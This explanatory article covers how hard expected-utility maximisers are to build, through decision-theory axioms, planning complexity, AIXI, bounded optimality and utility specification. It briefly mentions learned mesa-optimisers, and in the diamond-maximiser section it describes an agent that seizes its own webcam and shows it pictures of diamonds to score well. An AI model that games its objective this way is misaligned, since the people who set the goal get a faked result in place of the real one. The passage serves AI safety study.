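# How hard it is to build an expected-utility maximiser compared with other AI designs

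## What is an expected-utility maximiser?

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that scores the possible outcomes of each action open to it, weights each score by the probability of that outcome, and takes the action with the highest weighted average. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. Bernoulli proposed a version in 1738 to explain why sensible people turn down some gambles with attractive average payouts. Economists later used it to model human behaviour, and AI researchers used it as a pattern for machines. Much early writing on the dangers of advanced AI assumed that a sufficiently capable system would take this form. Critics reply that it is among the hardest designs to build, and that engineers get useful systems more easily in other ways. Part of the dispute is about how to define the term, since every system already counts as an expected-utility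 maximiser under the loosest definition.

### The formula

The definition has three ingredients. A utility function, U, gives every outcome a number, higher for more preferred outcomes. A probability model gives the chance of each outcome o if the agent takes action a, written P(o | a). The decision rule combines them:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

For each action, multiply the utility of every outcome by its probability, add up the products, and choose the action with the largest total.

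Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route or a slow one. Arriving by the fast route is worth 10, the route works 90% of the time, and failure is worth 0, so the route's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The slow route always works and is worth 8, so the robot takes the fast route. If the fast route's chance of success fell below 80%, the robot would take the slow one. It would also take the slow route if failure were worth −20, say because a stranded robot blocks a tram line. With the same odds, the fast route's expected utility would then be 9 − 2 = 7.

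Utility here measures preference, not money, and the preferences need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* retells Bernoulli's example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Paying 9,000 ducats for the ticket can be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. Both face the same odds and prizes, so the prizes must be worth different amounts to them.

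An expected-utility maximiser needs more than a ranking of outcomes. The same entry shows this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If being dry but encumbered scores 5, being wet scores 0 and being dry with free hands scores 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Whoever builds a maximiser therefore has to specify how much better one outcome is than another, because the wrong spacing can produce wrong actions even when the ranking is correct.

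The probability term also involves a choice of interpretation. Evidential decision theory reads P(o | a) as ordinary conditional probability, so it counts everything the action is evidence for. Causal decision theory counts only what the action would bring about. For example, people who carry umbrellas probably get rained on more than people who don't, but carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain. The two theories agree in ordinary cases, where the action is not evidence about the state of the world, and can disagree where it is.

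### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The best-known justification for averaging in this way is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, from the 1940s. It starts from preferences instead of numbers. (For a machine, "prefers A to B" need mean only that it picks A when both are on offer.) The options are lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give the four axioms in a form that translates easily into plain words:

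- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. It never finds two options incomparable.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so wonderful or so terrible that no odds could balance it.
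- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options leaves the preference between them unchanged. Imagine a coin toss in which heads brings the same prize whatever the agent picks. Its pick matters only on tails, so it should pick as if the coin had already landed that way.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

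The proof constructs the utility function from the agent's preferences. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. In the robot's case, the slow route is worth 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 because the robot would be indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the fast arrival and a 20% chance of the worst outcome. Even a handful of outcomes allows infinitely many lotteries, but one number per outcome is enough to determine the agent's preference between any two lotteries.

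If an agent's preferences already satisfy the axioms, the theorem guarantees that they can be summarised compactly. It contains no method for acquiring such preferences, predicting what an action will lead to, or finding the best action among many. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* says explicitly that the theory offers expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, and that rational people merely act "as if" they maximise it. There is also a dispute over whether rational agents must satisfy the axioms. Defenders of the axioms often appeal to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent whose preferences violate the axioms worse off for certain.

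### Explicit and as-if maximisers

"Expected-utility maximiser" can mean two things. An explicit maximiser contains a utility function, a model of the world and a procedure that searches for the best action. An as-if maximiser is any system whose choices fit some utility function, whatever happens inside it.

Two delivery robots might always drive the same routes, even though one computes expected utilities at every junction and the other follows a stored list of turns. An observer who sees only the driving cannot tell them apart, and the same utility function describes the behaviour of both. The difference in how they choose their turns starts to matter when a road closes in a way that the list does not cover. The first robot can work out a new route once the closure is marked on its map, whereas someone has to rewrite the second robot's list.

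*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on trained systems that develop objectives of their own, makes the same distinction. It uses "optimizer" only for a system that searches internally for outputs, plans or policies that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs and cannot be determined from its inputs and outputs alone. This category is somewhat broader than "explicit maximiser", because it does not require the system to weigh outcomes by probability.

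Philosophers have long argued over a parallel question about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), contrasts realists, who take utility to be a real quantity such as strength of desire, with formalists, who take it to be a convenient way of representing preferences. The formalist view suits an economist who only wants to predict purchases, but it is little help to an engineer who has to decide what to put in the machine. Several philosophers in the debate the encyclopedia reviews have also pointed out that anyone whose choices fit the expected-utility description also fits a rival description, on which their degrees of belief break the laws of probability and they fail to maximise expected utility, so a good fit alone does not show that a utility function is producing the choices.

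### Why any behaviour fits some utility function

A worse problem with the as-if reading is that it counts every system as an expected-utility maximiser. For any system, we can list what it does in each situation, where a situation is the full history of what the system has observed and done so far. We can then define a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history in which the system acts as listed at every step, and 0 to all others. The system maximises this function perfectly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in 2018, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* follows him in stating that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, namely one that rates that history above every other.

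A brick is an expected-utility maximiser, because by doing nothing it maximises a utility function that ranks histories in which it does nothing highest. A robot whose motors are controlled by a random number generator is one too, because it maximises a utility function that favours the exact movements it made.

This construction can fail if the function awards points step by step. Suppose the system normally switches itself off after an hour, and the function awards one point each time the system does what it normally does. A maximiser of that function would stay on, losing one point but going on to collect more. To prevent this, the function must award nothing after the first departure from normal behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI systems on human feedback, uses a function of this kind to show that a reward function for well-behaved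 AI exists in principle. The function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to the set of acceptable histories. According to the paper, a model would still need the capacity to represent the function, enough data to learn it and the right generalisation to new cases, and the trained agent would still have to behave accordingly.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still holds, and it constrains preferences when the list of outcomes is fixed in advance. For example, a diner who strictly prefers fish to beef, beef to chicken and chicken to fish violates the theorem's transitivity axiom. But if "fish when the alternative was beef" and "fish when the alternative was chicken" count as different outcomes, the diner's preferences are no longer circular. Utility functions over histories always allow outcomes to be separated in this way, because each choice has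 a different past from the ones before it.

Every machine ever built behaves as if it maximises expected utility for some utility function, if we can choose any function we like. The claim that expected-utility maximisers are hard to build is therefore false in this sense. It is substantive for two narrower kinds of system: explicit maximisers, which contain the components of an expected-utility calculation, and systems that must do well by a utility function from a limited class, fixed before anyone looks at their behaviour.

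Restricting an agent's preferences can greatly reduce how many numbers are needed to describe them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show this for preferences over trajectories, which are sequences of steps through a world. With the four axioms alone, any ordering of trajectories is possible, and each trajectory needs its own number. If the agent must also ignore the past when comparing futures, two numbers per step are enough: a reward, and a multiplier on everything that follows. A stronger axiom yields the plain sum of rewards used in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and a numerical score). Under the strongest axiom, only the start and end states count. A world with 100 states and 10 actions has at most 100,000 distinct steps, but up to 10<sup>60</sup> trajectories of 20 steps from a single starting point.

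Restricting what the utility function can depend on rules out some behaviour. If it can depend only on start and end states, no utility function fits an agent that strictly prefers driving round the block to staying parked when both leave the world in the same state. But a function that gives every state the same utility still makes all behaviour equally good, so a useful restriction must also exclude such functions.

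Shah concluded that fitting a utility function does not make a system goal-directed, in the sense of steering towards outcomes as circumstances change. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) disputes his wider case. But its title refers to a force, and a pressure on how systems develop is compatible with the logical point that any single history fits some utility function.

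### What a builder has to supply

An explicit maximiser needs a world model that assigns probabilities to the outcomes of each available action, a utility function that can score any outcome the model produces, and a search procedure that finds the action or plan with the highest expected utility. The computation needed for the search grows steeply as plans get longer. A chess programmer is given much of the world model and utility function, because the rules fix exactly how each move changes the board, and win, draw and loss supply the utilities. A programmer building a household robot has no comparable rules for how actions change a kitchen, and no agreed way to score the result.

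The other designs in this comparison lack some of these features. A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" to a scan. A tool AI computes an answer or a plan and leaves the acting to people, as a navigation app does. A reactive policy maps the current situation to an action without predicting the consequences, like a robot vacuum with the rule "if the floor is dirty, suck". A satisficer stops at the first option that is good enough. With a threshold of 7, the delivery robot would accept the slow route if it came up first and never examine the fast one. A language-model agent is a model trained first to predict text. It runs in a loop in which software carries out the actions it writes and returns the results.

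These categories overlap. A navigation app may well contain a map, a score for every road and a thorough search, and differ from an explicit maximiser mainly in that it doesn't drive the car.

Engineers can build an explicit maximiser either by writing and connecting the parts by hand or by training a model. In training, they specify an objective and a learning algorithm, which adjusts the model's parameters until the model scores well. The learning algorithm is an optimiser by the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, because it searches through possible parameters. The trained model may also be an optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser (a learned optimiser), or it may score well by using habits and rules of thumb, without any internal search.

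Some designs mix the two routes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes learning a reward function from human feedback and then training an agent on it, separating the objective from the behaviour. The paper argues that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising. That inference is safe if engineers install the learned function as the utility function of an explicit maximiser. It is weaker if the reward is only a training signal for a policy, because the trained policy may pursue something else. The paper lists a "reward-result gap" among its open problems, meaning that even with a correct reward model, engineers still need a way to make the agent reliably do what the reward favours.

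## How much computation does maximising expected utility need?

Even with a perfect world model and a perfect utility function, an engineer could be unable to find the action with the highest expected utility, because there are too many possibilities to check. Suppose an agent chooses from 10 actions at each step and may then receive any of 10 observations. Each step can go 100 ways, so ten steps allow 100<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>, different histories. A computer that scored a billion histories a second would need about 3,000 years to score them all.

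Sometimes the agent can skip nearly all of this work. How much it can skip depends on what it can observe and on how the utility function combines the parts of an outcome.

### When the agent can see the state of the world

A delivery robot that reaches the market square faces the same choices from there whichever streets it took. If its past doesn't affect what happens next or how much the rest of the trip is worth, it needs to work out the best route from the square only once. Dynamic programming uses this fact. It starts at the last step and works backwards, computing one value for each state at each step:

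$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

Here V<sub>t</sub>(s) is the highest expected total reward the agent can get from state s at step t, and r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in that state. The sum averages the value of the next state, s′, over its probabilities. If the world has 10 states and each observation reveals the current one, a step takes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 multiplications, so ten steps take 10,000 instead of 10<sup>20</sup>. The method works only if the utility of a history is a sum of rewards or has a similarly regular structure. If the utility function gave each history its own unrelated number, there would be no shared calculations to reuse.

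Researchers call a problem of this kind a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) classified three versions: one with a fixed number of steps, one with endless steps in which later costs count for less, and one with endless steps judged by average cost. All three could already be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Exponential growth is much faster, even for modest problems. For example, 50<sup>3</sup> is 125,000, while 2<sup>50</sup> is over 10<sup>15</sup>. The paper adds that highly parallel algorithms most likely cannot solve these problems, so a builder shouldn't expect to solve them almost instantly by using a very large number of processors.

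*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* points out that these results assume the problem's description lists every state. Real environments are rarely described that way. A kitchen described by 60 yes-or-no facts (whether the kettle is on, whether a drawer is open) has 2<sup>60</sup> states, more than 10<sup>18</sup>. Each added fact doubles the number of states, so even an algorithm that is efficient in the number of states soon becomes impractical. According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, a very compact description of the system can make it provably impossible to compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of that description.

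### When part of the state is hidden

Suppose that the robot knows the street plan but not which of the town's bridges is closed. It can no longer choose the best move from its location alone. It has to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and update it as clues arrive. Two robots in the same square may have different beliefs, and so different best moves, because only one of them passed a queue of cars. In the ten-step example, up to 10<sup>18</sup> histories can precede the last action, and each may lead to a different belief. The robot also has to consider actions whose only benefit is information, such as driving up a hill to look at the river.

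Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the version with partly observed states is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them. An agent that doesn't know the rules of its world faces a similar problem, because the rules are part of the hidden state. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) states that efficient algorithms find the optimal policy for a known, visible Markov decision process, but none finds the exact optimum when the process is unknown or only partly observable.

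With no limit on the number of steps, the problem can become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, showed this for the question of whether any plan's chance of success exceeds a given threshold. They adapted an older result about probabilistic automata, simple machines that move between states at random as they read a string of symbols. No algorithm can always tell whether some string makes such a machine finish in an accepting state with more than a given probability. An agent that acts without observing anything in effect chooses a string, with one symbol for each action, so no algorithm can answer every planning question either.

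A search through longer and longer plans will eventually find a good enough plan if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. The later journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, attributes this result to the combination of an infinite or indefinite time horizon and only probabilistic information about the system's state.

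Madani and colleagues' result also covers the case where later rewards count for less, but there it matters little in practice. Suppose each step gives a reward of at most 1, and each reward counts for 90% as much as it would have one step earlier. Everything after step 100 is then worth less than 0.0003 in total, against a possible maximum of 10. A planner that looks only 100 steps ahead therefore loses almost nothing, although planning those steps with hidden state may still take a great deal of computation. Whether the best policy beats some exact threshold remains undecidable, but few builders need to know that.

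### Which utility functions a fast agent can maximise

Even without hidden states or long horizons, a single round of choices can be intractable if the items chosen affect one another's value, as Camara (2021) shows in *Computationally Tractable Choice*. The paper is about consumers and investors, but it models the decision-maker as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so the results apply equally to software.

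An agent that can take or leave each of 50 items has 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, possible bundles to choose from. If utility is additive, so that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, the agent can make 50 separate decisions. If the items interact, it may have to compare whole bundles. At a billion bundles a second, comparing them all would take 13 days for 50 items and about 40 trillion years for 100.

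In Camara's example of interaction, a shopper can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. For each of two fruits, the shopper chooses whether it arrives if a coin lands heads or tails. Choosing heads for one and tails for the other guarantees a piece of fruit. A shopper who considers each fruit alone sees two equally good options each time, and may choose heads for both and get no fruit half the time.

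Trying every bundle is wasteful, but Camara's first theorem implies that there is no efficient method in general. The theorem concerns symmetric utility functions, under which it makes no difference which item supplies which amount, as when an investor doesn't care which share a dollar came from. If an agent always maximises the expected value of such a function in polynomial time, the function must be additive. The theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Camara cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed this.

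Camara's proof translates MAX 2-SAT, a problem known to be hard, into a choice among lotteries. MAX 2-SAT gives a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false" and asks for the assignment of true and false that satisfies as many as possible. For each variable, Camara offers the agent a choice of two lotteries, one standing for "true" and one for "false". One condition is then drawn at random, and a lottery pays 1 if the value it stands for satisfies that condition. If the agent cares only about the largest single payment, as the fruit shopper does, the expected utility of a bundle of lotteries equals the share of conditions satisfied. An agent that could quickly pick the best bundle could therefore quickly solve MAX 2-SAT, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. The full proof includes a similar translation for every symmetric utility function that isn't additive.

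The theorem excludes some ordinary preferences. An investor who cares only about total income, and values each extra dollar less than the one before, has a utility function that is symmetric but not additive. The result applies to every investor except one who is indifferent to risk.

Without symmetry, Camara needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The resulting condition is somewhat less strict and allows items to interact if the interactions are sparse enough. For example, a consumer's need for sunscreen and for a winter coat may both depend on where she lives. She can work out the best purchases for each town separately and then choose the town.

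Camara finds that for many objectives that are not of the tractable kind, an agent cannot combine three properties: choosing in polynomial time, guaranteeing itself some fixed fraction of the best achievable payoff, and choosing as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. A variant of the fruit example shows why. A hundred-sided die replaces the coin, and the shopper assigns a face to each of 100 fruits, with face 1 giving a very slightly higher payoff than the others. A shopper with an additive utility function puts every fruit on face 1 and eats one time in a hundred. A shopper following a greedy rule, which assigns one fruit at a time by choosing whatever helps most given the earlier choices, spreads the fruits over all the faces and eats every time. For the objectives in Camara's theorem, fast methods guarantee at least half the best payoff, but their choices violate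 the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A machine with limited time can therefore serve its builder's utility function better by not exactly maximising any utility function.

### AIXI, the maximiser with unlimited computation

Some theorists have set the cost aside to ask what the ideal agent would be. Marcus Hutter's answer, AIXI, is an agent that knows nothing about its environment at the start except that some computer program generates it. At step k, with a lifetime that ends at step m, AIXI chooses

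$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \big] \sum_{q \,:\, T(q,\,a_{1:m}) \,=\, o_{1:m} r_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. T is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and q is a program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs observations (o) and rewards (r). The last sum covers every program that reproduces everything AIXI has observed so far and then produces the particular future being considered. Each program has weight 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so simpler explanations of the past count for more. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The square brackets contain the total future reward, which serves as AIXI's utility function. The alternating maxima and sums are the backwards search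 from the ten-step example, which takes the best action at each choice and averages over the environment's possible responses.

No computer can evaluate this formula. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and no general procedure can identify them all, so AIXI can never finish adding up the weights. A computer could get better and better estimates by running more programs for longer, but it would never know how close they were. If two actions were equally good, their estimated values could keep changing order forever, and the choice would never settle. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem, because it can keep its current choice unless another action's estimate becomes clearly higher. Its choice eventually stops changing, but the agent cannot tell when that has happened.

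Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXItl, avoids the infinities by considering only programs of at most l bits and letting each run for at most t steps per decision. The programs here are complete strategies. Each proposes an action and claims an expected reward for it, and AIXItl follows the highest claim among programs that it can prove never overstate their prospects. The search for proofs takes place once, at the start, and takes time exponential in the length of the proofs allowed. Every decision after that costs on the order of t × 2<sup>l</sup> steps. At l = 100, enough for about a dozen characters of code, there are roughly 10<sup>30</sup> programs to run. A machine performing 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would need about 40,000 years per decision even if each program ran for a single step. (Much cruder approximations of AIXI do run, on small problems.)

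More computation would not solve the problem of choosing T. Program lengths depend on T, much as the length of a text depends on the language. This matters little for pure prediction, since switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program and enough evidence outweighs the difference. But an agent that acts may never collect that evidence. Someone could design T so that a very short program describes a world that behaves normally while the agent sits still, but never gives it any reward again once it moves. If sitting still brings some reward, AIXI with this machine may sit still forever. Nothing it observes will count against the belief that moving ends all reward, and it expects to lose too much reward by testing that belief. AIXI is still maximising expected utility perfectly, given a starting belief that somebody had to choose.

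### Does "intractable" mean "cannot be built"?

Complexity results of this kind do not show that expected-utility maximisers are impossible, because they concern the worst case and require the exact optimum on every problem in a class. A class can be intractable even if most of the problems engineers meet in it are easy. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, a standard engineering method, handles hidden states efficiently and exactly because it assumes that the system responds linearly, that costs grow with the square of the error and that noise follows a bell curve. Ortega and colleagues count this method among the severe simplifications that designers make in practice. The other common approach is to approximate, for example by sampling some possible futures instead of checking them all.

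An approximation algorithm can be fast in practice even when its worst-case running time is very long. In one family of hidden-state problems, the agent must reach a target, and every step carries a penalty. The known approximation algorithm for these problems can take doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially, but it runs efficiently on several well-known test problems.

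Camara responds to the complaint about worst cases in a 2023 summary of the work, *Tractable Choice*. Suppose an algorithm solves 99% of inputs in a minute and needs a year for the rest. A sensible person gives up after a minute and picks something reasonable. Camara agrees that this is a good policy but says it isn't rational in the standard sense, which requires the optimal choice every time. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it limits what the theorem shows about building machines, since a system that picks the best action 99% of the time could be extremely capable, and dangerous too. Camara's theorems also require good choices across a very wide range of menus. The 2021 paper notes that an algorithm can memorise the right answer for any single menu.

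The inference is also doubtful because the task is hard for any design. If finding the best delivery plan is intractable, a tool AI that reports the best plan faces the same problem as an agent that carries it out. For a reactive policy to always make the optimal move, someone would have to find those moves beforehand. Other designs need less computation when their builders accept results that fall short of optimal, and builders can accept this from an explicit maximiser too. A chess program that looks a few moves ahead and estimates the value of the resulting positions still contains a model, a utility function and a search, even though it often misses the best move.

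Maximising expected utility also doesn't take an unusual amount of computation compared with other decision rules. Expected utility is a weighted average, so the best plan for a whole problem consists of best plans for its parts. Dynamic programming relies on this property. *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2017) studies an extension of expected utility that describes human choices more flexibly but lacks the property. Finding the best plan under this extension is NP-hard (at least as hard as MAX 2-SAT) if plans can't involve randomising, but takes polynomial time if they can. Replacing expected utility to save computation could therefore easily make the problem harder.

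### Settling for good enough

The results do establish that a machine facing large problems must limit how much it computes, and researchers have proposed several principled ways to do it. Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI, proposed the oldest, satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Ortega and colleagues trace the recognition that expected utility is intractable to his work in 1956, soon after the theory took shape.

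Accepting an option that is good enough can save a lot of computation, because an agent can judge whether an option is good enough by looking at that option alone, but to know that it is the best, the agent has to know something about all the others. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million policies whose utilities ran from 0 to 1, with poor ones more common than good ones. Their agent drew policies at random and accepted or rejected each by a rule that favoured higher utility. A stricter rule meant a longer search, and each extra bit of effort improved the result by less than the one before. The total number of policies made no difference as long as the mix of good and bad stayed the same.

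This is because an agent with a fixed threshold can stop at the first policy that meets it. In their mix, one policy in ten has a utility of at least 0.81, so an agent that accepts 0.81 examines ten policies on average, whether there are a million or a billion. The advantage disappears if acceptable options are very rare. For example, if only one combination opens a safe, a thief who would accept any working combination still has to find that one.

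Satisficing doesn't specify where to set the threshold. Eric Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) treats thinking as an action, whose net value is the value of the better information it produces minus the losses it causes, including those from delay. Suppose a medical program could improve a patient's expected outcome by 5 points with one minute of further analysis and by 1 more point with a second minute, while each minute of delay worsens it by 2 points. The program should analyse for one minute and then act. In an emergency where each minute of delay worsens the outcome by 10 points, it should act at once on a rule of thumb. As Horvitz observes, a heuristic can then have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even for someone fully committed to expected utility.

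Horvitz's program still has to spend time estimating how much further thought would help. In Halpern and Pass's *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), the decision-maker chooses an algorithm instead of an action. An algorithm's utility depends on its output and on the computation needed to run it. In one of their examples, a secret number is locked in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination, and someone offers to reveal the first 20 digits. Under standard theory, this offer is worth nothing, because the digits give no information about the secret number. Yet anyone who has to open the safe would pay for them, since they cut the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. Standard theory leaves out this benefit because it assumes that computation takes no time or effort.

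What counts as rational changes when computation reduces a player's payoff. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) describe a game in which a player says whether a large number is prime. A right answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. Under traditional theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. If computation reduces the payoff, passing becomes the best choice for long enough numbers. But the framework doesn't reduce the payoff for the computation needed to find the best algorithm. Halpern and Pass say that this suits settings where players already have enough experience with the available algorithms, which someone designing a new kind of AI doesn't have.

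### The best program for a given machine

Bounded optimality takes the builder's point of view directly. Ortega and colleagues credit the idea to Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, who published it in 1995. Fix a machine M, an environment E and a utility function U, and consider every program p that M can run. The bounded-optimal program is

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \,\in\, \text{programs for } M} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U \mid p \text{ runs on } M \text{ in } E\,\big]$$

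This still maximises expected utility, but over programs instead of actions. It already accounts for the time spent computing, because a program that computes for too long acts late and scores badly. By definition, the machine can run the best program, unlike AIXI, which no machine can run.

The definition doesn't require p\* to contain U. The builder uses the utility function to compare programs, and the best program may be a list of rules. For a cheap robot vacuum with almost no memory, the bounded-optimal program is probably a handful of reactive rules that don't represent any goal. A utility function and a planner would need more memory and time than the vacuum has.

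A planner works better in other environments. Suppose that any of 20 roads on the delivery robot's round may be closed on a given day, giving 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, patterns of closure. A stored list of routes covering all of them might need a million entries, while a map and a route-finding procedure fit in a small program that handles every pattern. Searching is better if the robot has little storage but a few seconds to compute a route, whereas the list is better if it has ample storage and no time to search. The case for an explicit maximiser therefore gets stronger as situations become more varied, as long as the machine has time to search and the world is regular enough for a compact model to predict it. Even then, the bounded-optimal program may use stored habits for common cases and search only for rare ones, and its search may optimise a convenient proxy, such as route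 length, instead of U.

Finding p\* can itself be very hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* examines hidden-state problems with a fixed number of steps and considers only policies with a short description. Finding the best of these is easier than the unrestricted problem, assuming the relevant complexity classes differ, but still far harder than anything computer scientists expect to solve in polynomial time. Even calculating the expected reward of a single small policy is hard. A builder can at least do this search once, before the machine goes to work, and can stop at a program that is good enough.

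## How hard is it to specify a utility function over the world?

A utility function has to score every outcome the agent might bring about. Each yes-or-no fact added to the description of the world doubles the number of possible states, which makes a large world hard to score as well as hard to search. Suppose a household robot describes a home by 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether the stove is off and whether the cat has eaten, which allow 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, combinations. The builder could find the score of each combination as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof, by asking the owner what probability of getting the best outcome rather than the worst would make a gamble exactly as good as that combination. At ten seconds a question, asking about every combination would take about 340 years.

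### Shrinking the table

The interview gets much shorter if some features contribute to the score separately. In *Graphical models for preference and utility*, Bacchus and Grove (1995) represent utilities by working out which features interact and storing a small table for each group of interacting features. The same idea had already made large probability models practical.

In one of their examples, a person may be healthy or not and wealthy or not. Having both has a utility of 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1 and neither 0. The person prefers better odds of health whether rich or poor, but health adds 4 points to a rich life and only 2 to a poor one, so no sum of a health score and a wealth score gives the right utilities. This matters for choices between gambles. If separate coin tosses decide health and wealth, the expected utility is 2. If a single toss brings both or neither, it is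 2.5, although the chance of health and the chance of wealth are still one half each.

If none of the robot's 30 features interacted, 60 numbers would be enough, two for each feature. When only some features interact, Bacchus and Grove draw a graph that links two features if the owner cares how they occur together, even with everything else held fixed. They prove that the utility function is then a sum of small tables, one for each group of features that are all linked to one another, leaving out any group contained in a larger one. If the features form a chain, in which each interacts only with its neighbours, 29 tables of four numbers are enough. The owner could supply those 116 numbers in about 20 minutes. Expected utility is also easier to calculate, because the robot needs probabilities only for the combinations within each group.

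This simplification works only if the owner is right about which features interact. If she says that open windows are good and forgets to mention rain, the robot will open the windows in a storm. Bacchus and Grove also note that people often find it more natural to state goals and constraints than utilities, and that translating goals into utilities is hard because goals can conflict or apply only under certain conditions.

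### A maximiser for diamonds

A short table is useless if the machine can't determine which of the table's features are true in the situations it considers. To isolate this problem, Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, sets the task of writing a program that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. Unlimited computing power removes the limits on search, and the very simple goal avoids arguments about human values. The page, on the AI alignment website Arbital, measures diamond by adding up the time each carbon atom spends bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

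Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* tries to build this agent from AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that predict its observations. If the agent has a webcam, the program that best predicts the webcam's data might simulate the room atom by atom. But a program can store a simulation in any format, and no general rule extracts the number of diamonds from an arbitrary program. Only the program's output has a known meaning, because it must match the webcam's data. The builder can therefore write a utility function over webcam images but not over diamonds. An agent that maximises images of diamonds can succeed by seizing the webcam and showing it pictures of diamonds.

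One way around this is to allow only hypotheses in a format the builder can read. For example, every hypothesis could be a universe of simulated atoms, each with a number for its element and a list of the atoms it bonds to. Carbon is number 6, so a short program can count the carbon atoms that bond to exactly four other carbon atoms. The builder also supplies a fixed rule for translating each simulated universe into webcam data.

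This agent's goal is about diamonds, not images. But if its simulated atoms obey the physics of 1900, none of its hypotheses describes our universe, which has nuclei and quantum effects. When evidence of quantum physics arrives, the simplest explanation its hypotheses can offer is a universe of old-fashioned atoms containing a giant computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent will then try to make diamonds in that imagined outer universe, and it isn't clear what it would do in ours.

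A chemist who learned about protons would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for it. A better model can complicate this step by raising questions the old goal didn't answer. Carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so an agent that has just learned about neutrons has to decide whether it counts as carbon.

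Giving the agent modern physics would solve the problem only if physicists have nothing more fundamental to discover. A realistic agent would also run into the problem long before it discovered any new physics. It couldn't model everything atom by atom, so it would use rougher descriptions and replace them whenever it found more efficient ones. Each replacement could leave its utility function no longer referring to diamonds.

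### Rewarding observations or valuing the world

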